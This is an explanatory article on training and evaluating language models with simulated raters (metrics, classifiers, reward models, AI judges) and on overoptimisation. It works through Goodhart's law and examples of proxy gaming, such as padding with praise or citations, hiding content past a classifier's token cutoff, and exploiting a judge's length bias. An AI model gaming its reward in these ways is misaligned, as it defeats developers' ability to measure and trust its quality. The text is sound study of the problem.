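# Simulated feedback: automated metrics and classifiers in place of human raters, and what happens when systems are optimised against them

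## What simulated feedback is and what it is used for

Simulated feedback comes from a program instead of a person. The program, which researchers call a simulated rater or an oracle, scores a model's outputs or picks the better of two. Developers use the results to train or evaluate the model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a small example, in which researchers wanted a language model to write positive film reviews. They took the opening words of 25,000 reviews, generated four continuations of each with the model, and paired the four in all six possible ways. A sentiment classifier, a separately trained model that estimates the probability that a text is positive, scored every continuation, and the higher-scoring one in each pair was marked as preferred. The researchers then trained the language model on the resulting 150,000 preferences,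 which were produced without a human reader.

Other simulated raters are simpler or more elaborate than a classifier. An attribute metric is a fixed formula that measures one property of a text, such as its length or the words it shares with a reference text. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons or reactions to predict how much a rater will like an output. General-purpose language models now also serve as raters, using a prompt that describes what to prefer. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) traces this practice to Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers using written principles of harmlessness. It also lists many later projects that use GPT-4 or another commercial model as the rater.

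### How a model learns from a rater

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, and training changes the policy so that it earns more reward. In mathematics and programming, the reward can often come from a rule that checks the answer. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that most tasks have no such rule, and that developers have to build the reward from data.

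*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set out a procedure for training a reward model on human choices that Rafailov and colleagues still described as the usual one four years later. The starting policy writes several continuations of the same text, and a rater picks the best. Ziegler's team, at OpenAI, showed raters four continuations at a time, though pairs are more common now. The team asked for choices because people had trouble giving consistent numerical scores. They then fitted a reward model to the choices. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% for an output whose reward is higher by 1, and about 95% if it is higher by 3.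 Fitting adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Developers can use a reward model to improve outputs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. This repeats for many thousands of rounds. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it depends just as much on the quality of the preference judgements.

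Both routes move the outputs away from what the starting policy would have written, and KL divergence measures how far. For each output, the probability under the new policy is divided by the probability under the starting policy, and KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when nothing has changed. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a multiple of it from the reward during training because a reward model is reliable only for texts fairly like those it learned from, and because a policy trained for positive sentiment without this penalty ends up writing incoherent text.

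For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs gives about 6 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence for the same improvement, so divergence is useful for tracking one method over time but is a poor way to compare two methods.

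Two more terms from the same research are "proxy score" and "gold score". The proxy score is the one a developer optimises. The gold score is the one treated as the truth in an experiment, and it may come from people or from a second, fixed model. The same program can supply either score, depending on how it is used. In the film-review experiment, the sentiment classifier supplied the gold score, and a reward model fitted to its verdicts supplied a proxy. If a company trained a chatbot to score well on the same classifier in the hope of pleasing customers, the classifier's score would be the proxy and the customers' opinions would supply the gold score.

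### Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The large model's score (the gold score) rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' score (the proxy score) kept rising. This is called overoptimisation, meaning that further optimisation raises the proxy score while the gold score stalls or falls.

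They present it as an instance of Goodhart's law. The law comes from a 1975 article on UK monetary policy, in which the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart calls it "a throwaway line in a speech". Keith Hoskin generalised it into a rule about measures and targets in a 1996 chapter on accountability, and a year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

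The older version is more informative than the popular wording. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Reward models have the same weakness. Suppose that among the answers raters compared, the longer ones really were better. A reward model that picks up on length will score those answers correctly, but a policy trained on it will write longer and longer answers until it leaves the range in which length indicated quality. This is one of four kinds of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The popular wording also claims too much for cases like Gao's, where optimising the proxy did real good for a while, and a developer needs to know how long that lasts.

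### Why developers simulate

Simulated feedback is used mostly because human raters are expensive. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $300 for every 1,000 comparisons. Using prompted language models as simulated raters cost $6 or $12 for the same number, depending on the version. The 100,000 comparisons in Gao's experiment would have cost about $30,000 at the human price. These are 2023 prices for short, simple tasks, and expert raters would presumably cost more.

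Researchers also have to pay for human feedback repeatedly. Many training methods need judgements of the current policy's latest outputs, so labels collected earlier are of limited use for a new algorithm, and each new setting that a researcher wants to try needs a fresh round. Evaluation adds to the cost. Dubois and colleagues estimate that having people judge a single model on their 805 test instructions costs $242. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* lists the time human feedback takes, alongside its cost, as a reason for automating.

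Besides saving money, using a simulated rater means the experimenter knows exactly what the rater prefers, which isn't possible with real people. Rafailov and colleagues could plot how much true reward each method earned because the classifier's score defined the true reward. In a similar test, Ziegler and colleagues could calculate the best possible policy and see how close theirs came.

### Three uses, which need different evidence

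The oldest use of simulated feedback is to stand in for people while researchers are still developing a method. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, wanted to know whether a translation system could improve from users' quick star ratings. To avoid a full user study, they took BLEU, a metric that scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation, and distorted its scores to make them as coarse, erratic and biased as human ratings. Before hiring anyone, Ziegler and colleagues tested their procedure with a sentiment classifier as a "mock labeler". They found that 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices were enough to nearly match the results of training directly on the classifier's score.

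Researchers still use simulated feedback. One experiment in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) simulates two groups of raters who disagree. The majority scores only for brevity, while the minority's score is 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. The experimenter can set the minority at 1% or 20% of the raters and see which group the trained model serves. It would be nearly impossible to recruit real people who fit these preferences and proportions so exactly.

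For this use, the simulated rater can be wrong about many individual texts, as long as the method that does best in simulation also does best with human raters.

A second use of simulated feedback is to train systems that people will use, as developers do with Constitutional AI and its successors. For this use, it doesn't help that the simulated rater ranks methods correctly. The evidence has to come from people judging the optimised system, because optimisation pushes the system towards outputs that the simulated rater judges least reliably.

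Simulated raters are also used as evaluators, where their errors can be harder to notice. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries from their method with summaries from a rival, and checked the results with a human study. People preferred the new method's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 54% of the time with a prompt that asked about conciseness, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt, which would have made the rival look better. Yet on individual judgements the simpler prompt agreed with people slightly more often (70% against 67%, where two people agreed with each other 65% of the time). A simulated rater can agree with people on most individual judgements and still give the wrong overall result, because errors that lean one way, here towards longer and more repetitive summaries, add up.

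A rater that suits one of these purposes may be a bad choice for another, as *AlpacaFarm* shows most clearly. Dubois and colleagues built a deliberately inconsistent simulator from 13 different prompted raters and reversed a quarter of its verdicts at random. Models trained on this noisy simulator improved and then got worse under heavy optimisation, as models trained on human verdicts did. Models trained on a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt showed no such decline, so a researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that one can optimise far longer than is safe. The noisy simulator was therefore better for studying over-optimisation, but it did not help as a source of training data. When people compared the resulting models with a fixed reference model, the one trained on the noisy simulator won 43% of the time, no better than the 44% it started from. Training on the single GPT-4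 prompt gave 50%, and training on human verdicts gave 55%.

Some studies use the same simulated rater to provide training feedback and to grade the results. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a training method that needs fewer than 20,000 choices to match what a standard method achieves with 200,000. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all of the "human" choices and graded the results. They argue that the findings should carry over to people because this rater is much larger than the models in training, so its preferences are more complex than those models could easily represent. Using a larger rater is a sensible precaution, and the tenfold reduction in choices is good evidence of how fast the method learns this rater's preferences. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would learn the preferences of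 a crowd of people as fast.

### Two gaps

A simulated rater can mislead because it differs from the people it replaces, and human feedback is sometimes more useful for training. In the simulated-robotics experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the simulated rater judged by the task's true reward, so its verdicts were correct by definition. On most tasks, human feedback was between half as efficient and equally efficient. On the Ant task, which involved a four-legged robot, human feedback worked considerably better, apparently because people were told to favour a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint for learning. The human results come from a single run per task, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

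What real raters approve can also differ from what people want. Ziegler and colleagues found this when they used 60,000 human comparisons to train a model to summarise articles and forum posts. The raters preferred the model's summaries even to ones that people had written, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. One explanation they offer is that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and that some raters, short of time, checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers concluded that asking the same raters to evaluate the model was "perilous", since it could show only that the training had fitted those raters, and they published samples so that readers could judge the summaries.

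A simulator that matched human raters perfectly would still leave any gap between their ratings and human intent. The raters in Ziegler and colleagues' study rewarded copying, and a perfect imitation of them would have done the same. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiment, which measures the mismatch between a reward model and the labels but cannot measure a mismatch between the labels and human intent.

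The two gaps often add up. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat human labels, AI judges and automatic checks alike as imperfect proxies for what developers want. When an AI judge replaces people, they argue, the training target becomes one model's approximation of human values, with that model's own blind spots and biases added. Close agreement between a program and human raters is therefore a reason to trust the program only to the extent that the raters were right.

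## How simulated raters are built

To build a simulated rater, a developer picks a formula or model that scores outputs, then decides how to turn the scores into the kind of feedback a person would give, such as a star rating or a choice between two texts.

### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE score a text by counting the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) it shares with a reference text that a person wrote. Researchers use BLEU mostly for translations and ROUGE mostly for summaries.

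Lin's *ROUGE* gives an example small enough to score by hand. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police".

BLEU starts from precision, the share of a candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. In "police kill the gunman", three of the four single words match, for a precision of 3/4. Only one of the three word pairs matches ("the gunman"), for a precision of 1/3. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these precisions, here the square root of 3/4 × 1/3, or 0.5. "The gunman kill police" has the same matching words and pair, so it also gets 0.5, even though it reverses who killed whom.

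Two corrections prevent simple ways of inflating the score. An n-gram is counted at most as many times as it appears in a single reference, so "the the the the" gets a word precision of 1/4 instead of 4/4. A brevity penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c) when a candidate of c words is shorter than a reference of r words. The two-word candidate "the gunman" has perfect precision, but with a four-word reference the penalty reduces its score to e^(−1), about 0.37.

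BLEU normally counts n-grams of up to four words. Neither of Lin's candidates shares a three-word run with the reference, so each has a three-word precision of zero, which makes its whole score zero. *CIDEr* (2014), a paper on scoring image captions, notes that BLEU compares whole collections of text well but individual sentences poorly, because longer matches are rare in a single sentence. The usual remedy is smoothing. One common version adds one to both the matches and the totals for n-grams of two words or more. The precisions for both "police kill the gunman" and the reversed sentence then become 3/4, 2/4, 1/3 and 1/2, with a geometric mean of 0.5, so the two sentences still get the same score.

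ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the candidate. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" both score 1/3 on ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs. A variant called ROUGE-L distinguishes them by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The first candidate shares three words in order with the reference and scores 3/4, while the second shares two and scores 2/4. But "the gunman police killed" also scores 2/4, because ROUGE-L counts only one of "the gunman" and "police killed".

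Recall measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate, so extra words in the candidate don't lower it. This did little harm in the summarisation contests Lin had in mind, where summaries had a set length, such as 100 words. Without a limit, a system could raise its recall by writing more.

Both metrics compare surface wording, and neither uses the source text. *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) points out that BLEU does not directly capture synonyms, paraphrase or coherence between sentences. A correct translation in different words loses points, and an invented fact lowers the score about as much as a harmless rewording of the same length.

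### Length and reading level

Other attribute metrics don't need a reference. The simplest is length, and a score for brevity is length with the sign reversed. The widely used Flesch–Kincaid reading-level formula estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text as 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. "Police killed the gunman" has four words and six syllables, so its grade is 1.56 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about 3.7.

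Any rearrangement of those four words gets the same grade, even if it is nonsense. A system can also lower the grade of a long text by splitting its sentences in half, whether or not that makes the text easier to follow. Such formulas are still convenient as definitions of the truth in an experiment, because anyone can check them.

### Classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs on Amazon product reviews marked as positive or negative. They used the log odds that a text is positive as the reward. This is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the text is positive. A text with a 90% probability of being positive has odds of 9 to 1 and log odds of 2.2. At 99% the log odds are 4.6, and at 99.9% they are 6.9.

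The probability itself would be a poor reward near the top of its range, since going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than 0.01. The same step adds 2.3 in log odds, so the policy still has something to learn from. But log odds have no upper limit, so a policy can keep increasing its reward by adding praise well after any reader would have called the text positive.

The classifier takes the whole text as input and needs no reference, but it only estimates sentiment. It was also trained on customer reviews, whereas Ziegler and colleagues applied it to passages from books, each with a 24-token continuation by the model. Wording that indicates a satisfied customer does not always indicate a cheerful scene in a novel.

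### Learned quality metrics

Learned metrics are trained to predict the overall quality score that a person would give. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) presents one for translation that uses the source sentence, the candidate translation and a reference translation. A multilingual language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then compares the candidate's embedding with each of the other two by multiplying them number by number and taking their absolute differences. A small neural network converts these comparisons, together with the embeddings of the candidate and the reference, into a score. Training reduces the squared difference between these scores and human ones.

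The human scores can be of several kinds. Rei and colleagues trained one version on 173,000 translations to predict how much editing each would need, and another on 12,000 customer-support messages in which trained annotators had marked errors. A third learned from pairs of translations, through training that moves the better translation's embedding closer to the source and reference than the worse one's. This makes it closely related to a reward model.

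COMET compares embeddings, so it can give credit for a paraphrase, which BLEU cannot do. But it averages over all the words of a sentence to get the sentence's embedding, so a single wrong name or number could have little effect on the average.

In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent Google metric built on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight language model. MetricX-25 takes as input the source, the translation, a reference if there is one, and language labels, which can specify a dialect. In one example, the reference has the British spelling "draught", the translation has "draft", and the target language is labelled as British English.

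MetricX-25 learned from human scores that an annual translation competition collected between 2015 and 2023. Juraska and colleagues added artificial bad translations that left out part of the source, lacked punctuation, or were fluent but unrelated to the source, because the competition data contained too few such cases for the metric to learn to recognise them. Like reward models, learned metrics are unreliable on kinds of text that are missing from their training data.

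### Weighted sums and automatic assembly

Developers often care about several qualities, so they add up a weighted score for each. The weights determine how much of one quality can be traded for another. One of the human scoring schemes behind COMET counts a minor translation error as 1, a major error as 5 and a critical error as 10, and subtracts a penalty based on the total from 100. For sentences of equal length, ten minor errors lower the score as much as one critical error. People mark the errors in this scheme, but GemSpanEval, the companion to MetricX-25, predicts errors and their severity automatically, and developers could apply the same weights to its output.

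The components also need a common scale. If sentiment runs from −7 to 7 in log odds and brevity from 0 to 1, giving each a weight of 50% makes the sum almost entirely a measure of sentiment.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of both components and weights. The system needs a description of the task and a small set of outputs, usually fewer than 100, with human feedback. The feedback can be as simple as a thumbs up or down. A language model first writes 17 candidate metrics, each a prompt for a language model judge. Ten each judge a single criterion, five use a detailed rubric, and one includes worked examples. The system tunes the last one automatically.

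The system adds these to a bank of 48 published metrics. Every metric has a "metric card" describing its purpose and limitations, and a search over the cards selects the 30 metrics that look most relevant. The system runs those 30 on the labelled outputs and converts each metric's scores to standard deviations from that metric's average, which puts them all on the same scale.

Partial least squares then sets the weights by finding the weighted sum of metrics that varies most closely with the human labels, with the squared weights required to add up to 1. In the form Ryan and colleagues use, each metric's weight is proportional to its correlation with the labels. Two metrics with correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 would get weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The system keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and refits the weights using only those.

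Finally, it drops any metric written by the language model that has a negative weight, since these are all supposed to rise with quality. Published metrics can keep a negative weight because some, such as length, may fall as conciseness rises. The user gets a report of the metrics and their weights.

This method suits small samples, but it has drawbacks. The weights are not adjusted for overlap between metrics, so two that measure nearly the same thing both count in full. With few labels, some of the 48 published metrics will match the feedback by chance, so the system uses only newly written metrics when it has fewer than 80 labelled examples. Ryan and colleagues found that a metric built with one language model works less well when another runs it, so users should rebuild their metrics when they change models.

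MetaMetrics and DnA-Eval are two recent designs for simulated raters. MetaMetrics fits a regression to a fixed set of existing metrics. DnA-Eval uses no human labels. A language model names three qualities that matter for a given request and assigns a weight to each, and a language model then scores the answer on each quality.

### From scores to preferences

The simplest way to turn two scores into a preference is to always choose the option with the higher score. Ziegler and colleagues' mock labeller used this deterministic rule.

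A more realistic rule uses the Bradley–Terry model with one more parameter, the rationality constant β. The probability that the rater prefers output A to output B is

P(A over B) = e^(β·R_A) / (e^(β·R_A) + e^(β·R_B)),

where R_A and R_B are the scores. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the formula approaches the deterministic rule.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives text A a 90% probability of being positive and text B 80%. Their odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, so their log-odds scores are 2.20 and 1.39. With β = 1, the simulated rater prefers A with probability 9/(9 + 4), or 69%. With β = 5, the probability is 98%.

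The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, and a gap of 0.1 between two translations is large, but with β = 1 the rater would prefer the higher-scoring one only 52% of the time. β would have to be about 22 to raise that to 90%.

The choice of rule matters because learning from a perfectly consistent rater is easier than learning from people. One answer from a deterministic rater shows which of two texts scores higher. With β = 1, one answer about the sentiment pair is wrong 31% of the time, and the majority of three independent answers is still wrong 23% of the time. A method that needs few answers from a consistent rater might need many more from people, or fit their errors.

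### B-Pref's fallible teachers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark, *B-Pref*, to find out how much such errors matter. The learner controls a simulated robot in four tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, pressing a button with an arm, and sweeping an object into place with an arm. A simulated teacher compares pairs of clips of the robot's behaviour, each 25 or 50 time steps long. The teacher scores each clip by adding up its reward under the task's built-in reward function, which serves as the truth.

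The teacher program, SimTeacher, handles each pair as follows:

1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a "skip" threshold, it discards the question.
2. If the two totals differ by less than an "equal" threshold, it calls the clips equally good.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference from the Bradley–Terry formula. A discount factor γ can reduce the weight of earlier moments in the clip.
4. With probability ε, it reverses the answer.

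Lee and colleagues defined six teachers. One, the oracle, makes no errors. Each of the others differs from it in one setting, which isolates the effect of each flaw.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Always prefers the clip with the higher total |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Errs often on close pairs and rarely on clear ones |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten, however clear the pair |
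| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Equal threshold above 0 | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step carries less than 1% of the last step's weight. Each of the two thresholds is 10% of the reward that the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip, so the skipping teacher becomes harder to satisfy as the robot improves. Lee and colleagues used moving thresholds because reward scales differ between tasks. But they left β at 1 throughout, so the stochastic teacher is probably noisier on some tasks than on others.

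B-Pref tested two learning methods. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. PEBBLE, which three of the four B-Pref researchers had developed, has the robot try varied behaviour before the first question, so that the early clips are worth comparing. It also rescores all the robot's past experience whenever the reward model changes. The benchmark divides each method's result by what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with the true reward. The experimenters ran every combination ten times.

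PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most settings. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the oracle and from the skipping and equal teachers, whose answers are never wrong, but both often did badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. Tests with only a perfect teacher, as in earlier studies, would not have revealed this.

Label smoothing, a standard remedy for wrong labels, has the learner treat each answer as 95% certain instead of 100%. Lee and colleagues tried it on the two-legged walking task with the mistake teacher, and it helped only marginally.

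On difficult tasks such as four-legged walking, the skipping and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle. The oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are practically the same, so the learner presumably wastes training on a difference that doesn't matter. The option to answer "neither" or "both" can therefore make a rater more useful, but many simulated raters lack it.

B-Pref shows that errors matter, but the researchers chose round numbers for its settings, and people may be much less consistent. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four short texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time. On sentiment, they agreed with the raters they had hired only 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Choosing among four similar texts is harder than choosing between two clips, so these figures don't translate directly into an error rate for B-Pref, but they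 suggest that 10% may be low for human raters.

### Noise measured from real ratings

Nguyen and colleagues took more care to match human data. In their simulation, a translation system produces one translation of each sentence and receives a rating, without ever seeing a correct translation. Smoothed sentence-level BLEU stands in for the rating an expert would give on average. The researchers then distorted this score in three ways, one at a time.

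The first distortion is rounding. People rate in whole stars, so the program replaces a score s between 0 and 1 with round(g·s)/g. With g = 5 there are six possible ratings (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), and with g = 1 there are only two, 0 and 1.

To simulate random variation in ratings, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 translated sentences that several non-expert crowdworkers had each rated from 0 to 100. They took the average rating of a sentence as its true score and measured how widely individual ratings spread around it. Raters agreed about very good and very bad translations and disagreed about middling ones. Nguyen and colleagues modelled the standard deviation as 0.64s − 0.02 for true scores s below 50 and as 67 − 0.67s for scores from 50 upwards. The standard deviation is therefore about 13 for a score of 20, 33 for a score of 50 and 7 for a score of 90. Each simulated rating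 is drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on the true score. A factor λ scales the variance, with λ = 1 matching the crowdworkers.

Skew simulates raters who are consistently harsh or generous by raising each score to a power ρ. With ρ = 4, a score of 0.3 falls to 0.008, and with ρ = 0.5 it rises to 0.55.

The team first trained German-to-English and Chinese-to-English translation systems on about 190,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. The systems then made one pass through about 165,000 source sentences, learning only from the simulated ratings. Undistorted ratings raised average sentence-level BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 38.3 to 41.1 for German and from 32.8 to 33.9 for Chinese. BLEU computed over a whole test set of new sentences also rose, by 1.8 points for German and 0.9 for Chinese.

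Rounding did no harm as long as there were at least six possible ratings, and even ratings of 0 or 1 produced some improvement. Most levels of skew preserved at least 90% of the gain. Only extreme harshness (ρ = 4) reduced it substantially, by up to 35%, because nearly all ratings were close to zero.

Random variation did the most harm. The systems could tolerate about 20% of the crowdworkers' variance without loss, but at the full level the gain shrank by about 30%. Nguyen and colleagues write in their introduction that realistic noise does not significantly degrade the results. That seems too generous given the 30% loss, although the systems still improved.

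These distortions are also milder than real raters' errors because none of them changes which translation is better on average. Random variation cancels out over many ratings, skew keeps the order of the scores, and rounding can create ties but never reverses a pair. Most of B-Pref's teachers have the same property. The exception is the myopic teacher, which consistently prefers a clip that ends well to a better one that ends badly.

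Collecting more ratings helps a learner overcome random errors but not a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, because the new ratings contain the same bias. Dubois and colleagues tried to reproduce both problems in their noisy simulator, where each prompt can have its own bias and the reversed verdicts add random error.

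## What theory predicts when an imperfect rater is optimised

When a developer optimises a system against an imperfect rater, random rating errors make the real improvement smaller than the scores suggest. But a consistent bias that inflates the scores of a few bad outputs can leave the system worse than it was before optimisation.

### Random noise

Suppose every output has a true quality, and its proxy score is that quality plus an independent random error. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If an output has a proxy score of 4, its expected quality is 2. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the score. When the variances differ, quality accounts for a share of the score equal to its share of the variance:

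expected quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Gao and colleagues prove a version of this formula for any mean values, and show that it nearly holds for errors with other distributions if the errors stay within a narrow range.

Suppose a developer draws 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. Proxy scores have a variance of 2, so they are spread √2 times as widely, and the highest of 100 averages 3.55. Half of that, about 1.77, is real quality. With a perfect rater, the chosen output's quality would have averaged 2.51.

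Optimising against the noisy rater therefore achieves 71% of the improvement possible with a perfect one. In this model, that share always equals the correlation between proxy and quality, so a rater with a correlation of 0.9 achieves 90% of the possible improvement. With 1,000 draws, the winning score averages 4.58 and the quality 2.29. Quality is lower on average than the winning score suggests, but more optimisation never reduces it. Gao's team saw the gold score fall, and concluded that noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

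### A rare output with a high score

Three possible outputs are enough to produce a fall.

| Output | Probability under the starting policy | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The rater correctly ranks A above B, but it scores C, the worst output, slightly higher than either. Under best-of-n sampling, the developer keeps C whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The developer keeps B only if every draw is B, which happens with probability 0.49ⁿ, and otherwise keeps A.

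| n | Keeps A | Keeps B | Keeps C | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.1% | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The proxy score keeps rising as n grows, but average quality peaks at n = 4. Quality rises at first because selection mostly replaces B with A. By n = 10 there is almost no B left to replace, but the chance of drawing at least one C keeps growing. From n = 19 onwards, the developer would do better to take a single output without looking at its score. As n grows further, average quality approaches 0.4.

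This rater is good by ordinary standards. Given two different outputs from the starting policy, it scores the better one higher 92% of the time, and its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with quality. The figures for the noisy rater, which never did any harm, are only 75% and 0.71. An agreement test on typical outputs consists almost entirely of comparisons between A and B, and a developer who labelled 50 outputs would expect to see C once.

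Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty behaves the same way. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(score/w), where w is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this exponential tilting and shows that it raises quality when the reward matches quality and can amplify the reward's errors when it does not. In the three-output example, a penalty weight of 0.04 gives an average quality of 0.86, slightly higher than best-of-n achieves at any n. Reducing the weight to 0.005 lowers the quality to 0.55.

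### What KL divergence measures

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. One draw from the starting policy is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n lands at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n draws can be the highest and the other n − 1 must fall below it. The starting density is 1 everywhere, so the KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n outputs, which equals log n + (n − 1) × the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

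Quality does not appear anywhere in this derivation. If the rater gave out scores at random, the divergence would be exactly the same. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.6 nats. In the noise model, quality is still rising at that point, while in the three-output example it has collapsed. (The formula assumes that no two draws tie. With only three outputs ties are common, and the true divergence is 3.1 nats.)

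KL divergence therefore measures how strongly the developer has selected for high scores, not whether the high-scoring outputs are good. For methods other than best-of-n, it isn't a reliable measure of selection either. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

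### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant divide proxy failures under optimisation into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Real cases often combine them.

Regressional failure occurs in the noise model, where selecting for a high score also selects for errors that inflate the score. If a developer samples 100 translations and keeps the one with the highest BLEU score, the winner will usually be a decent translation that also happens to share the reference's wording, so its score overstates its quality. Any imperfect measure has this problem to some extent.

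Extremal failure occurs when optimisation selects outputs unlike those for which the proxy worked well. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In one, the proxy simplifies a relationship, and the simplification matters only at the extremes. The Flesch–Kincaid formula always scores shorter sentences as easier to read. This is roughly right for ordinary prose, but a policy that fully optimised the score would write one-word sentences that nobody could follow. In the other version, the relationship changes at a boundary. A toxicity classifier that processes only the first 512 tokens of a text could classify short replies perfectly, but a policy that learned to write longer ones could put anything after the cut-off. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour can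 change sharply as optimisation increases.

In causal failure, the developer changes the proxy in a way that does not affect quality. Careful writers tend to check their facts and cite sources, so a reward model trained on their answers may learn to give higher scores to answers with citations. A policy trained on this reward model can raise its score by adding citations without becoming more accurate. Best-of-n only chooses among texts that the policy already writes, so it leaves the causal links intact, whereas reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes and can break them.

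Adversarial failure requires a second party with different goals. Suppose a public leaderboard ranks chatbots by the verdicts of a known AI judge, and the judge favours long answers. A company can move up the ranking by training its chatbot to give long answers. This makes the ranking less informative, even though the organisers have not optimised anything.

### Leaving out something that matters

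Most automated metrics measure only some of the qualities people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but the optimiser's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

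Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase one included in the score, and get a higher score.

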